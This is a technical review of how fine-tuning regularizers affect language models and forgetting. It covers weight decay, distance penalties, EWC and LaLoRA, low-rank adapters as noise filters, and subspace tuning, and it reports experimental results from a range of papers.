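A KL penalty compares the model with its base on text the trainers choose, and its effect depends on that choice. A penalty on the weights requires no text and takes little compute. Most fine-tuning runs already include one, ordinary weight decay, but it pulls the weights toward zero, which in full fine-tuning means away from the base model.

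### How far does ordinary decay move a model?

AdamW, the most common optimizer, applies decay separately from the gradient:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,u_t-\eta\lambda\,w_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_t$ the step computed from the gradients and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999999. Over 1,000 steps, they shrink by about 0.1 percent.

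Each weight is the sum of its base value and its update, and weight decay shrinks both. The update loses at most 0.1 percent of its length, which is far too little to filter out noise. The base values also shrink by 0.1 percent, a systematic side effect that occurs in every run, whatever the seed.

Whether the shrinkage matters depends on the size of the update. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight base models with their released instruct versions. The average distance between the two sets of weights ranged from 0.6 percent of the base weights' length for Mistral-7B to 15.6 percent for Llama-3.2-1B. Shrinking the base weights by 0.1 percent moves them a sixth as far as the smallest of these updates and less than a hundredth as far as the largest.

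RL changes weights less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found a two- to sevenfold difference in two Qwen models. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), full RL fine-tuning changed the attention and feed-forward weights of a 14-billion-parameter model by only 0.11 percent. Decay at the settings above would move the weights about as far as that entire RL run did. But RL often uses lower learning rates, which weaken the decay in proportion.

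Rounding can also erase weight decay. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighboring values differ by at least 0.4 percent, so shrinking a stored weight by one part in a million leaves it unchanged. Altaf's first runs lost most of their gradient updates in a similar way.

Stronger decay can damage a model. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) added tokens for Indian languages to an existing model. To train only the new tokens' rows in the vocabulary matrices, they set the gradients of the old rows to zero. But AdamW kept decaying the old rows, which moved by about 4 percent over 8,000 steps. At the peak learning rate of 0.0001, a decay of 0.05 would be enough to cause this. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, fell from 71.5 to 34 percent during this training. Raj and colleagues fixed the problem by restoring the old rows after every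 step.

There is little evidence on how the strength of ordinary weight decay affects full fine-tuning of language models. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) tried several strengths and found a minimal and noisy effect on the loss, as expected from the arithmetic. Decay has much more time to act in pretraining, where *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger decay steadily narrowed the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text.

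### What does a distance penalty remove?

The distance penalty of Li and colleagues, also known as L2-SP, pulls toward the base weights instead. If $\tilde w$ is the weight after the optimizer's step, the penalty changes it to

$$w=\tilde w-\eta\lambda(\tilde w-w^0).$$

In this form, the usual strength of 0.1 would do almost nothing. If the update would otherwise grow at a steady rate for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, halving its final length would take a $\lambda$ of about 160. When the penalty is part of the loss instead, Adam rescales it together with the gradient, and much smaller values can have a large effect. Strengths from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

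In *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Tian, Huang and Kira (2024) measured the effect over a wide range of regularization strengths. They fine-tuned a CLIP model to classify clip art, then tested it on clip art and on photographs, paintings, sketches and quick drawings.

| Penalty strength | Distance from base | Accuracy on clip art | Accuracy on other images |
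|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 79.9% | 41.3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.53 | 79.8% | 41.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9% | 41.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7% | 37.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3% | 14.9% |

At a strength of 0.001, the penalty shortened the update by 42 percent but lowered accuracy on clip art by only 1 point. The part it removed contributed little to the new skill, as one would expect of noise. But removing it didn't improve accuracy on the other images, and without repeated runs we can't tell whether the removed part varied by chance. Stronger penalties prevented the model from learning the task.

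Tian and colleagues proposed applying the penalty only to some layers at each step. Their method, selective projection decay, penalizes a layer when

$$-g^{\top}(w-w^0)<0,$$

where $g$ is the gradient on the current batch of examples. The left side is negative when the current batch would push the layer back toward its base, against the direction in which earlier batches had moved it. The penalty then limits or reverses the growth of that layer's update. At its standard strength, it returns the layer to its previous distance from the base if the latest step increased that distance.

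The rule is similar to comparing updates across repeated runs, but it compares batches within one run. A change can grow if most batches push the weights that way and new batches don't reverse it. This should suppress some of the noise from the order and choice of examples, but it can't detect a side effect that every batch reinforces.

At a distance of 0.34, the selective method scored 80.7 percent on clip art and 45.3 percent on the other images, while the uniform penalty scored 78.9 and 41.1 percent, so accuracy depended on where the weights moved as well as how far. On ImageNet, the selective method averaged 50.1 percent on four shifted test sets, compared with about 46 percent for both ordinary fine-tuning and the uniform penalty. Interpolating between the base and fine-tuned models after training gave a higher average, 55.6 percent, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet itself by about 3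 points.

A uniform penalty can also work well. When Tian and colleagues trained a model to label every part of a photograph, the distance penalty raised its score from 66.0 to 73.5 on clean images and from 44.0 to 56.7 on corrupted ones.

The evidence is weaker for language models. Low-rank adapters for LLaMA-7B averaged 77.8 percent on eight commonsense tests with the selective method and 74.7 percent with AdamW and uniform decay. But the AdamW score came from an earlier paper, and the comparison doesn't include how much scores varied between seeds.

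### Why decay on an adapter pulls toward the base

With a low-rank adapter, ordinary weight decay does regularize toward the base model, because it shrinks only the factors $A$ and $B$ of the update $BA$. Each decay step multiplies both factors by $1-\eta\lambda$. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) points out that this multiplies the product by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$, so the update shrinks about twice as fast as it would if decay acted on it directly. Adapters also tend to train at higher learning rates, which makes the update shrink faster still. At a learning rate of 0.0005 and a decay of 0.1, anything the adapter learns at the start shrinks by about 10 percent over the next 1,000 steps unless further training reinforces it.

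If training continues until the gradient and the decay balance, decay on the factors also affects weak and strong parts of the update differently. We can describe an update $\Delta=BA$ by its singular values $\sigma_i$, the strengths of its independent directions. With the singular value decomposition $\Delta=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, one way to split the update into factors is

$$B=U\Sigma^{1/2},\qquad A=\Sigma^{1/2}V^{\top},$$

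which gives $\|A\|^2=\|B\|^2=\sum_i\sigma_i$. No other split has a smaller average squared norm, because

$$\sum_i\sigma_i=\operatorname{tr}(U^{\top}BAV)\le\|A\|\,\|B\|\le\tfrac12\big(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2\big).$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) uses to derive the same bound. The second holds because $(\|A\|-\|B\|)^2$ can't be negative. Penalizing the factors by $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2)$ therefore amounts to penalizing the update by $\lambda\sum_i\sigma_i$, where the sum is the update's *nuclear norm*. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) states the equivalence for adapters, whose update must also stay within the chosen rank.

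The equivalence holds at the minimum of the penalized loss. *GPart* (2026) notes that elsewhere the factors' norms only set an upper limit on the size of the update. Even so, *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) found that the factor norms closely matched the nuclear norm throughout training of an image classifier. AdamW's decay is also not exactly equivalent to a penalty in the loss.

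### Subtracting a constant from every singular value

Suppose the fine-tuning data point to an update $Y$ that contains both the intended shift and noise, and that the loss has the same curvature in every direction. Training then minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|\Delta-Y\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\sigma_i(\Delta).$$

The solution keeps the directions of $Y$ and replaces each singular value $y$ by $\max(y-\lambda,0)$. To see why, take a single direction with strength $\sigma=ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are its sizes in the two factors. At the minimum the gradients balance the decay:

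$$(y-ab)\,a=\lambda b,\qquad (y-ab)\,b=\lambda a.$$

Either both sizes are zero, or they are equal and $\sigma=y-\lambda$. If $y$ is below $\lambda$, both must be zero. This is the lasso applied to singular values instead of individual weights.

Suppose the intended shift in a 100-by-100 matrix is a single direction of strength 10, and every entry also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise has a total length of about 10, the same as the shift, but it is spread over 100 directions, and the strongest has a singular value of only about 2. Subtracting 2 from every singular value therefore keeps about 80 percent of the shift but only about a tenth of the noise. With equal curvature everywhere, a distance penalty that kept 80 percent of the shift would also keep 80 percent of the noise.

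The result depends on the shift being concentrated. If a shift of the same length were spread evenly over all 100 directions, it would have a strength of 1 in each, and the penalty would remove most of it. RL updates therefore seem better suited to this penalty than supervised updates. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, the strongest direction of the RL updates carried nearly all the gain in reasoning, while supervised updates needed many more directions.

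Ordinary decay may be too weak to produce this pattern in practice. At the adapter settings above, a direction that the data no longer support takes about 10,000 steps to shrink by 63 percent. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) trained GPT-2 adapters on Shakespeare for 500 steps and found some evidence of the predicted effect. Stronger decay lowered the ratio of the sum of the update's singular values to its Euclidean length, which means the update was concentrated in fewer directions.

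### A test with wrong labels

In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) added a known amount of noise to training data by replacing up to 60 percent of the labels at random. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to classify texts using this data. The correct label was still the most common one for each kind of text, so the model had a signal to learn. Memorizing the wrong labels is erratic drift, because a new random draw would produce different ones.

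The table compares training without a penalty, with a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, and with a penalty on the update's singular values. It shows accuracy on correctly labeled test data at 60 percent label noise, with standard deviations over five random draws of the wrong labels.

| Dataset | No penalty | Distance penalty | Singular-value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 44.1 ± 0.9% | 78.4 ± 1.9% | 81.1 ± 1.1% |
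| DBpedia | 73.7 ± 1.1% | 96.7 ± 0.4% | 97.9 ± 0.3% |
| Yahoo Answers | 41.0 ± 0.9% | 61.3 ± 0.4% | 65.9 ± 0.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 29.8 ± 1.0% | 38.6 ± 1.5% | 42.8 ± 2.4% |

Both penalties clearly separated signal from noise here. The distance penalty accounted for most of the gain, and the singular-value penalty added 1 to 5 points. The spread in accuracy across runs fell on two datasets and rose on the other two, but it is a poor measure of how much noise the model absorbed because, without a penalty, every run memorized a different set of wrong labels and ended up about equally inaccurate.

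This experiment doesn't include early stopping. Andriianov and colleagues trained for 25 passes through the data and tested the final model because they assumed trainers would have no clean data for choosing a stopping point. However, they did use clean data to choose the penalty strengths. A model usually learns the common pattern before it memorizes exceptions, so stopping early might have achieved much of the same gain.

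A penalty on singular values isn't always the better choice. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* trained image classifiers whose weight matrices were products of two factors. Penalizing the squared length of the product gave better models than ordinary weight decay on the factors.

### Penalizing the weights that older tasks use

A plain distance penalty treats a change to a crucial weight the same as a change to an irrelevant one. In 2017 Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which charges more for changing weights that matter to earlier tasks:

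$$L(w)=L_{\text{new}}(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^0)^2 .$$

The importance $F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to weight $i$, measured on data from the old tasks. These values are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix, so EWC approximates a KL penalty on old-task inputs.

As with the KL penalty, each direction keeps a share $c/(c+\lambda f)$ of its shift, where $c$ is the curvature of the new task's loss along that direction and $f$ is the direction's importance to the old tasks. The invented figures below compare EWC at $\lambda=100$ with a plain distance penalty at $\lambda=1$.

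| Change | $c$ | $f$ | Kept by EWC | Kept by distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, in a direction the old tasks ignore | 10 | 0.01 | 91% | 91% |
| Intended, in a direction the old tasks use | 10 | 10 | 1% | 91% |
| Drift that affects the old tasks | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Drift that affects neither task | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 91% | 9% |

EWC is selective when the intended shift lies in directions that the old tasks don't use. If the old tasks use the same directions, EWC blocks the shift. For example, if trainers want a model to use a city's new name but the old-task data are full of the former name, EWC will treat the weights that produce the former name as important and resist changing them. EWC also leaves drift alone when its effect doesn't show up in either dataset, whereas a distance penalty would remove most of that drift.

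Measuring each weight's importance separately also introduces errors. Suppose an old task depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does no harm, but EWC penalizes both changes. If the task depends on the sum of 1,000 weights and all of them rise by the same amount, EWC underestimates the damage by a factor of 1,000. These errors may partly explain why Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting so poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' digit task.

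A moderate penalty can still work very well. *GAIN* (2026) trained adapters for GPT-2 Large on a series of text domains, using EWC at three strengths.

| Strength | Improvement on new domains | Loss on earlier domains |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 24.3% | 11.7% |
| 1,000 | 24.1% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 21.5% | −5.3% |
| 100,000 | 14.7% | −11.7% |

At a strength of 1,000, EWC removed almost three quarters of the forgetting and kept 99 percent of the learning. At the two higher strengths, the model improved on the earlier domains (hence the negative losses) but learned less of the new ones.

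How trainers estimate importance also matters. In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an adapter to teach an image classifier a series of tasks. Without a penalty, the classifier scored 98.9 on a measure of learning new tasks and 87.6 on a measure of retaining old ones. A penalty based on a fixed importance estimate from the pretrained model raised the old-task score to 93.2 but lowered the new-task score to 94.7. When the researchers instead estimated importance for the product of the adapter's two factors and updated the estimate after each task, the classifier scored 98.0 on new tasks and 94.5 on old ones.

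### LaLoRA

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its method, LaLoRA, takes a small batch of examples from each of several source tasks that the model should still be able to do. Before fine-tuning, it computes each adapter weight's gradient on these examples, squares it, and sums the results over the tasks to get the weight's importance. Fine-tuning then penalizes each weight's squared distance from its starting value, multiplied by that weight's importance.

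In the main experiment, Sliwa and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The source tasks were three commonsense and science tests. The table compares LaLoRA with plain LoRA and with a distance penalty that weights all adapter weights equally. Standard deviations are over three seeds.

| Method and strength | Source tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
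| Plain LoRA | 60.9 ± 0.9% | 24.8 ± 0.7% |
| LaLoRA, 10 | 63.5 ± 0.4% | 25.3 ± 2.3% |
| LaLoRA, 10,000 | 65.2 ± 0.4% | 25.8 ± 0.4% |
| LaLoRA, 100,000 | 65.7 ± 0.3% | 24.9 ± 0.9% |
| LaLoRA, 1,000,000 | 65.9 ± 0.1% | 22.3 ± 0.9% |
| Equal weights, 0.0005 | 63.3 ± 0.4% | 24.8 ± 1.4% |
| Equal weights, 0.01 | 65.7 ± 0.2% | 19.1 ± 2.3% |

LaLoRA and the equal-weight penalty both reached 65.7 percent on the source tasks, but LaLoRA scored almost 6 points higher on GSM8K, so knowing which weights mattered clearly helped. It helped less on MATH, a harder set of problems, where LaLoRA scored 7.0 percent with 64.9 percent on the source tasks, and the equal-weight penalty scored 7.8 percent with 64.4 percent.

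LaLoRA also provides some evidence that early stopping is not a substitute for regularization. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, plain LoRA's accuracy on new math problems peaked at the seventh of 15 passes through the data, when it had already lost about 5.4 points on the source tasks. LaLoRA was 6 points ahead on the math problems at that pass. On MATH, LaLoRA's lead at plain LoRA's best pass was only 0.6 points.

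LaLoRA assigned zero importance to 2,752,512 adapter weights, exactly the number of weights in the $A$ matrices. Because $B$ starts at zero, changing $A$ at that point doesn't affect the outputs, so the gradient of $A$ is zero. The penalty therefore acts only on $B$. On average, the weights in $B$ moved about 1/26 as far as in plain LoRA, while those in $A$ moved slightly farther. Much of plain LoRA's movement was apparently unnecessary for learning the math problems.

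The importance estimate needs very little data. One batch per source task reduced forgetting about as much as two or three batches or the full datasets. Examples from just one of the three tests, such as WinoGrande, also reduced forgetting on the other two, though using all three worked best. But Sliwa and colleagues measured forgetting on the same three tests that supplied the examples, and those tests are fairly similar, so the results don't show whether the penalty would protect coding or conversation.

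It is also unclear whether LaLoRA makes repeated runs more alike, and three seeds are too few to settle the question. On the source tasks, the standard deviation between GSM8K runs fell from 0.9 points with plain LoRA to between 0.1 and 0.4 with the penalty. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.1 with plain LoRA and between 0.1 and 0.5 with the penalty.

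## When does a low-rank constraint filter noise?

The singular-value penalty weakens every direction of an update, while a low-rank adapter limits how many directions the update can have. This limit filters noise if the intended shift fits in those few directions and most of the noise doesn't. For one simple kind of noise, we can calculate exactly when this happens.

### A signal in a large noisy matrix

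Suppose that full fine-tuning changes a weight matrix with $n$ rows and $n$ columns by

$$Y=x\,uv^{\top}+E .$$

The intended shift has a single direction of strength $x$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1. The entries of the noise $E$ are independent and have variance $1/n$. In a large matrix, the strongest direction of this noise has a singular value of 2. If $x$ is below 1, adding the shift leaves the top singular value at 2, and the leading singular vectors are no closer to $u$ and $v$ than random vectors would be, so they can't be used to recover the shift. If $x$ is above 1, the leading singular value $y$ and the squared alignment of its vectors with $u$ and $v$ are

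$$y=x+\frac1x,\qquad \cos^2=1-\frac1{x^2}.$$

A shift of strength 2 therefore appears at 2.5, with a squared alignment of 0.75.

If we keep only the strongest direction of $Y$, the result retains a share $1-1/x^4$ of the shift, averaged over the noise. The table applies these large-matrix formulas to a width of 100, where the noise has a total length of 10.

| Strength of the shift | Leading singular value | Squared alignment | Shift kept | Noise kept |
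|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 80% | 18% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 94% | 17% |
| 10 | 10.10 | 0.99 | 100% | 14% |

Above the threshold, this truncation keeps a much larger fraction of the shift than of the noise, and this difference grows with the size of the matrix. At a width of 4,096, a shift of strength 2 makes up only a thousandth of the update's squared length, but truncation keeps 94 percent of the shift and less than 3 percent of the noise.

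Trainers who don't know the right rank could instead keep every direction whose singular value exceeds a cutoff. Keeping the leading direction gives a squared error of $x^2+y^2-2xy(1-1/x^2)$, and dropping it gives $x^2$. The two errors are equal at $x=\sqrt3$, where the singular value is $4/\sqrt3$, or about 2.31. Matan Gavish and David Donoho proved in 2014 that this is the best cutoff for a low-rank signal in a large square matrix with this noise. Because the cutoff minimizes total error, it can completely remove a real shift, such as one of strength 1.5, which appears at 2.17.

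A rank that is too high also lets noise through. With one true direction in a matrix of width 100, keeping the 16 strongest directions retains about two thirds of the noise. A rank that is too low loses part of a shift with many directions, and no rank can recover a shift spread too thinly. For example, a shift of total length 5 falls below the threshold in every direction if it is spread evenly over more than 25 directions.

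### Why an adapter differs from a truncated update

LoRA never computes the full update and then cuts it down. It trains inside the limit from the start, so the directions it learns depend partly on the random starting values of $A$. Because $B$ starts at zero, one step of plain gradient descent with gradient $G$ and learning rate $\eta$ sets it to $-\eta GA^{\top}$. The update is then

$$BA=-\eta\,GA^{\top}A .$$

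The $r$ random rows of $A$ determine which part of the gradient changes the weights at first. If $A$ has $k$ columns and its starting values are normally distributed, the first updates of two runs with different seeds have a cosine similarity of about $r/(k+r+1)$, even when their gradients are identical. At $k=4{,}096$, this is 0.004 for rank 16 and 0.06 for rank 256. A lower rank therefore makes the first weight updates less similar across runs, though the runs' outputs may still agree, as they did for the brain-encoding and CLIP adapters.

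Rank also makes little difference early in training. Most implementations multiply $BA$ by $\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is a constant, so the first update is an average of $r$ random terms, and its expected value is the same at every rank. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. The early learning curves were so similar that the researchers worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank. The rank limit is therefore unlikely to filter out much at that stage.

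Training noise isn't independent across the entries of a matrix either. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is $gx^{\top}$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient at its output, so it has rank one. Noise from the choice of examples is a sum of such terms and can concentrate in a few directions. If one odd answer in a chatbot's training data contains hundreds of tokens whose gradients all point the same way, it could add a direction stronger than the intended shift. Truncation would keep that direction, and LoRA could learn it too.

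### How many directions does the intended shift need?

RL on mathematics can work with a rank-1 LoRA, which changes each matrix along only one direction. Thinking Machines trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on two sets of math problems and tried several learning rates for each rank. As far as they could tell given the noise in RL, rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

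Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information RL feedback contains. For each answer, the policy gradient is a direction multiplied by one number, the *advantage*, which measures how much better the answer scored than others to the same prompt. The direction comes from the model and its answer, so only the advantage carries new information about the reward. If each answer supplies about one bit, 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supply about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters.

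The same comparison suggests that low rank doesn't filter errors in RL feedback. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter could store about 6 million bits, almost 20 times as much as the feedback contains. It therefore has room for all of the feedback, including a faulty checker's mistakes. Rank 1 works here because the task needs few directions, so its success doesn't show that the adapter filters noise.

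Supervised training supplies far more information, roughly one bit per token if the model has to memorize the text. On large collections of instructions and reasoning examples, adapters of low and medium rank kept up with full fine-tuning at first, but then their loss improved more slowly. Lower ranks tended to fall behind sooner. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) also found that full fine-tuning learned code and mathematics better than LoRA did when training resembled pretraining, and that full fine-tuning's updates had a high rank. In instruction tuning, higher adapter ranks closed most of the gap.

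An adapter's location can matter more than its rank. In the Thinking Machines experiments, rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones did not improve results.

### Does a lower rank mean less forgetting?

Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning or common regularization methods. Later comparisons, such as the web-text experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, have made this finding less certain.

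In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in the weights by comparing each weight matrix's singular vectors before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to the existing vectors, whereas LoRA often added strong new vectors with little similarity to any of the old ones, which they called *intruder dimensions*. In LLaMA2-7B, these appeared at ranks up to 256 but not at rank 2,048.

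The intruder dimensions caused much of the forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a LLaMA2-7B model with a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics and scaled the strongest intruder in each matrix down to 30 percent of its size. This undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 percent. When they instead scaled down an original singular vector of similar strength, forgetting increased. The pattern did not depend on the adapter's random seed, so intruder dimensions are a systematic side effect, which the low-rank constraint helps to create.

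One plausible reason is that a low rank concentrates the same change in fewer, stronger directions. An update of length 8 has strength 8 if it lies in one direction, but strength 1 in each direction if spread evenly over 64. A strong enough direction produces a new leading singular vector, as the strong signal does in the noise matrix.

When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to equal accuracy on single tasks, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning. It forgot more at high learning rates, and also when they trained the model on six tasks in a row and merged the adapter into the weights after each. In that sequence, every task added its own intruder dimensions, and the model forgot the most with the lowest-rank adapters.

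In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) analyzed a two-layer network that learns one task with all its weights and a second through an adapter. Exact equations describe the network's errors on both tasks in the limit of very many inputs. Raising the adapter's rank improved learning of the second task only until the rank matched the number of features that task required. Beyond that point, forgetting of the first task continued to grow.

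If this carries over to language models, the best rank is the smallest one that can represent the intended shift. But in the model of Marchetta and colleagues, every training step uses a new, correctly labeled example, and random differences between runs vanish in the limit. So the extra forgetting at high rank is a side effect, and the theory doesn't address erratic drift. Freezing the hidden units that mattered most to the first task worked better than lowering the rank. It greatly reduced forgetting, and the network still learned the second task. Small image classifiers showed the same pattern.

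Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, argues that rank hardly matters when tasks use sufficiently different directions. The paper proposes that forgetting follows

$$\mathcal F=a\,(1-\cos^2\theta)+b,$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the directions in which two tasks push the weights, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. On synthetic tasks with chosen angles, this term had a correlation of 0.994 with forgetting, and ranks from 1 to 32 gave nearly identical results.

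The evidence from real tasks is much weaker. Steele tested only ranks 4, 8 and 16. On a series of image-classification tasks, forgetting varied with rank, from 8.6 percent at rank 4 to 13.5 percent at rank 8. The correlation between the angle term and forgetting was −0.507, the opposite of the law's prediction. Steele attributes this to differences in task difficulty and found a positive correlation in six of seven layers when analyzing each layer separately. The fitted law also predicts more forgetting when two tasks use more separate directions, which is surprising because tasks are usually kept apart to reduce interference.

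A rank constraint also doesn't limit the strength of each direction. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, observed that an adapter's singular values grew during training while performance on the original task fell. Their method caps each singular value at a chosen quantile of the base matrix's singular values, and they report better learning with less forgetting. Their theoretical argument relies on the product of the update's size and the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information. That eigenvalue is probably close to zero in a large network, so the experiments support the method better than the theory does.

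### Can low rank replace the KL penalty in RL?

A low-rank adapter might hold an RL run near its base without a KL penalty. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derived an upper limit on the KL divergence that training can produce:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\lesssim\mu e^{\mu},\qquad \mu=\sqrt{rk}\,\big(\|B_0\|\,\|\Delta A\|+\|A_0\|\,\|\Delta B\|\big).$$

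Here $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting factors, $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are their changes, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest singular value. The limit rises with the rank $r$, but it applies only to a single layer that makes yes-or-no predictions, and only while the changes are small. To get a formula in terms of known settings, the derivation also assumes that both factors start at random values, whereas $B$ normally starts at zero. This formula depends on rank mainly through $(2\sqrt r+\sqrt d+\sqrt k)^2$, where $d$ is the number of rows. For a square matrix of width 2,048, this term grows by only 43 percent between rank 4 and rank 128.

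In experiments, rank had a larger effect than the KL penalty. Rottman and colleagues trained three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on grade-school math for 300 steps. The KL divergence from the base model was about ten times as large at ranks 64 and above as at ranks 16 and below. Removing the KL penalty changed average accuracy by about 2 points or less on every test.

Low rank may also have limited some of the learning. For Gemma-3-1B without a KL penalty, accuracy on new grade-school problems rose steadily with rank, from 48.2 percent at rank 4 to 52.3 percent at rank 128. Accuracy did not rise steadily for the other two models. Each setting was run with only one seed, so differences this small could be noise.

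Without the penalty, full fine-tuning of the same Gemma model collapsed to zero reward. With a rank-16 adapter, the reward stayed just below 4.0 with or without the penalty. The learning rate may explain part of this difference. Thinking Machines found that full fine-tuning works best at about a tenth of LoRA's learning rate. The paper gives only one rate, which may have been too high for full fine-tuning if both methods used it.

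A high rank can also make RL fail. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the Qwen3-8B base model without a KL penalty on 5,399 very hard math problems. Accuracy was 79.3 percent at rank 1 and still 77.3 percent at rank 32. The table shows the results at other ranks and with larger batches.

| Rank | 64 answers per batch | 128 per batch | 256 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
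| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

A second seed gave nearly the same results at rank 64 (73.8, 8.6 and 4.2 percent), and rank 256 failed again. The collapse is therefore a repeatable effect of these settings.

Two results are evidence against the idea that low ranks succeeded by filtering out noise in the gradient. Larger batches make the gradient less noisy by averaging it over more answers, yet they caused rank 64 to collapse as well. (They also allow fewer steps in one pass through the data, which explains the slower learning at rank 8.) Full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit, scored 77.3 percent with the smallest batch, so more freedom to absorb noise can't by itself be the cause of the collapse.

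The optimization settings are a more likely cause. Thinking Machines trained the same base model on a larger set of problems from the same source and found almost identical learning curves for different ranks and for full fine-tuning. They chose the best learning rate for each rank and kept it constant, whereas Kazakov and Javat used the same rate for every rank and lowered it over time. An earlier abstract of *Structure Over Scale* attributed the collapse to high-rank adapters earning rewards through degenerate solutions. The current version attributes it to a combination of rank, batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule.

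An adapter's nominal rank is also a poor guide to how many directions it uses. Kazakov and Javat measured *effective rank*, which is low when a few directions hold most of an update's squared size. It was 4.7 at nominal rank 8, 13.8 at 64 and 18.0 at 256, so the rank-256 adapter concentrated its change in fewer than 20 directions.

### Choosing which directions to change

Chavan and colleagues, whose KL penalty failed to protect a model trained on finance questions, had more success by choosing the directions of the update. Their October 2026 method, *subspace tuning*, starts from the singular vectors of each base weight matrix. It protects the strongest $k$ of them on the output side, $U_k$, and on the input side, $V_k$. The optimizer proposes an ordinary step $\Delta W$, and the method applies

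$$\Pi(\Delta W)=(I-U_kU_k^{\top})\,\Delta W\,(I-V_kV_k^{\top})$$

instead. The model can then change only how weak input directions affect weak output directions. With 99 percent of the directions protected, a square matrix of width 4,096 has 41 free directions on each side. If the protected set stays fixed, the update has a rank of at most 41, so this is also a low-rank constraint. Unlike LoRA, it uses the base model to decide where the update may go.

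The projection has to be applied after the optimizer computes its step, because Adam's rescaling can push a projected gradient back into the protected directions. Chavan and colleagues showed this by training a model with 0.5 billion parameters on eight short sentences. When they projected only the gradient, 69 percent of the weight change fell in the protected directions, and the loss on unrelated sentences rose by 0.72 nats per token. Projecting the optimizer's step instead kept the weight change out of those directions and reduced the rise to 0.13, compared with 13.0 for ordinary training.

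The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine, and the table shows averages over the four. OPLoRA is an earlier method that places a low-rank adapter between two projections of the same kind, but its published settings protect only the 16 to 128 strongest directions.

| Training | New tasks | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 81.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8% | 37.6 |
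| OPLoRA, published settings | 74.7% | 63.1 |
| OPLoRA, 99% protected | 74.8% | 73.1 |
| Subspace tuning, fixed directions | 75.7% | 79.6 |
| Subspace tuning, directions updated every 10 steps | 79.5% | 74.9 |

With fixed directions, subspace tuning matched the average gain of ordinary fine-tuning and removed 97 percent of the forgetting. Of the two versions of OPLoRA, the one that protected more of each matrix scored 10 points higher on older abilities and no lower on new tasks, so the choice of directions mattered a great deal even for a low-rank adapter.

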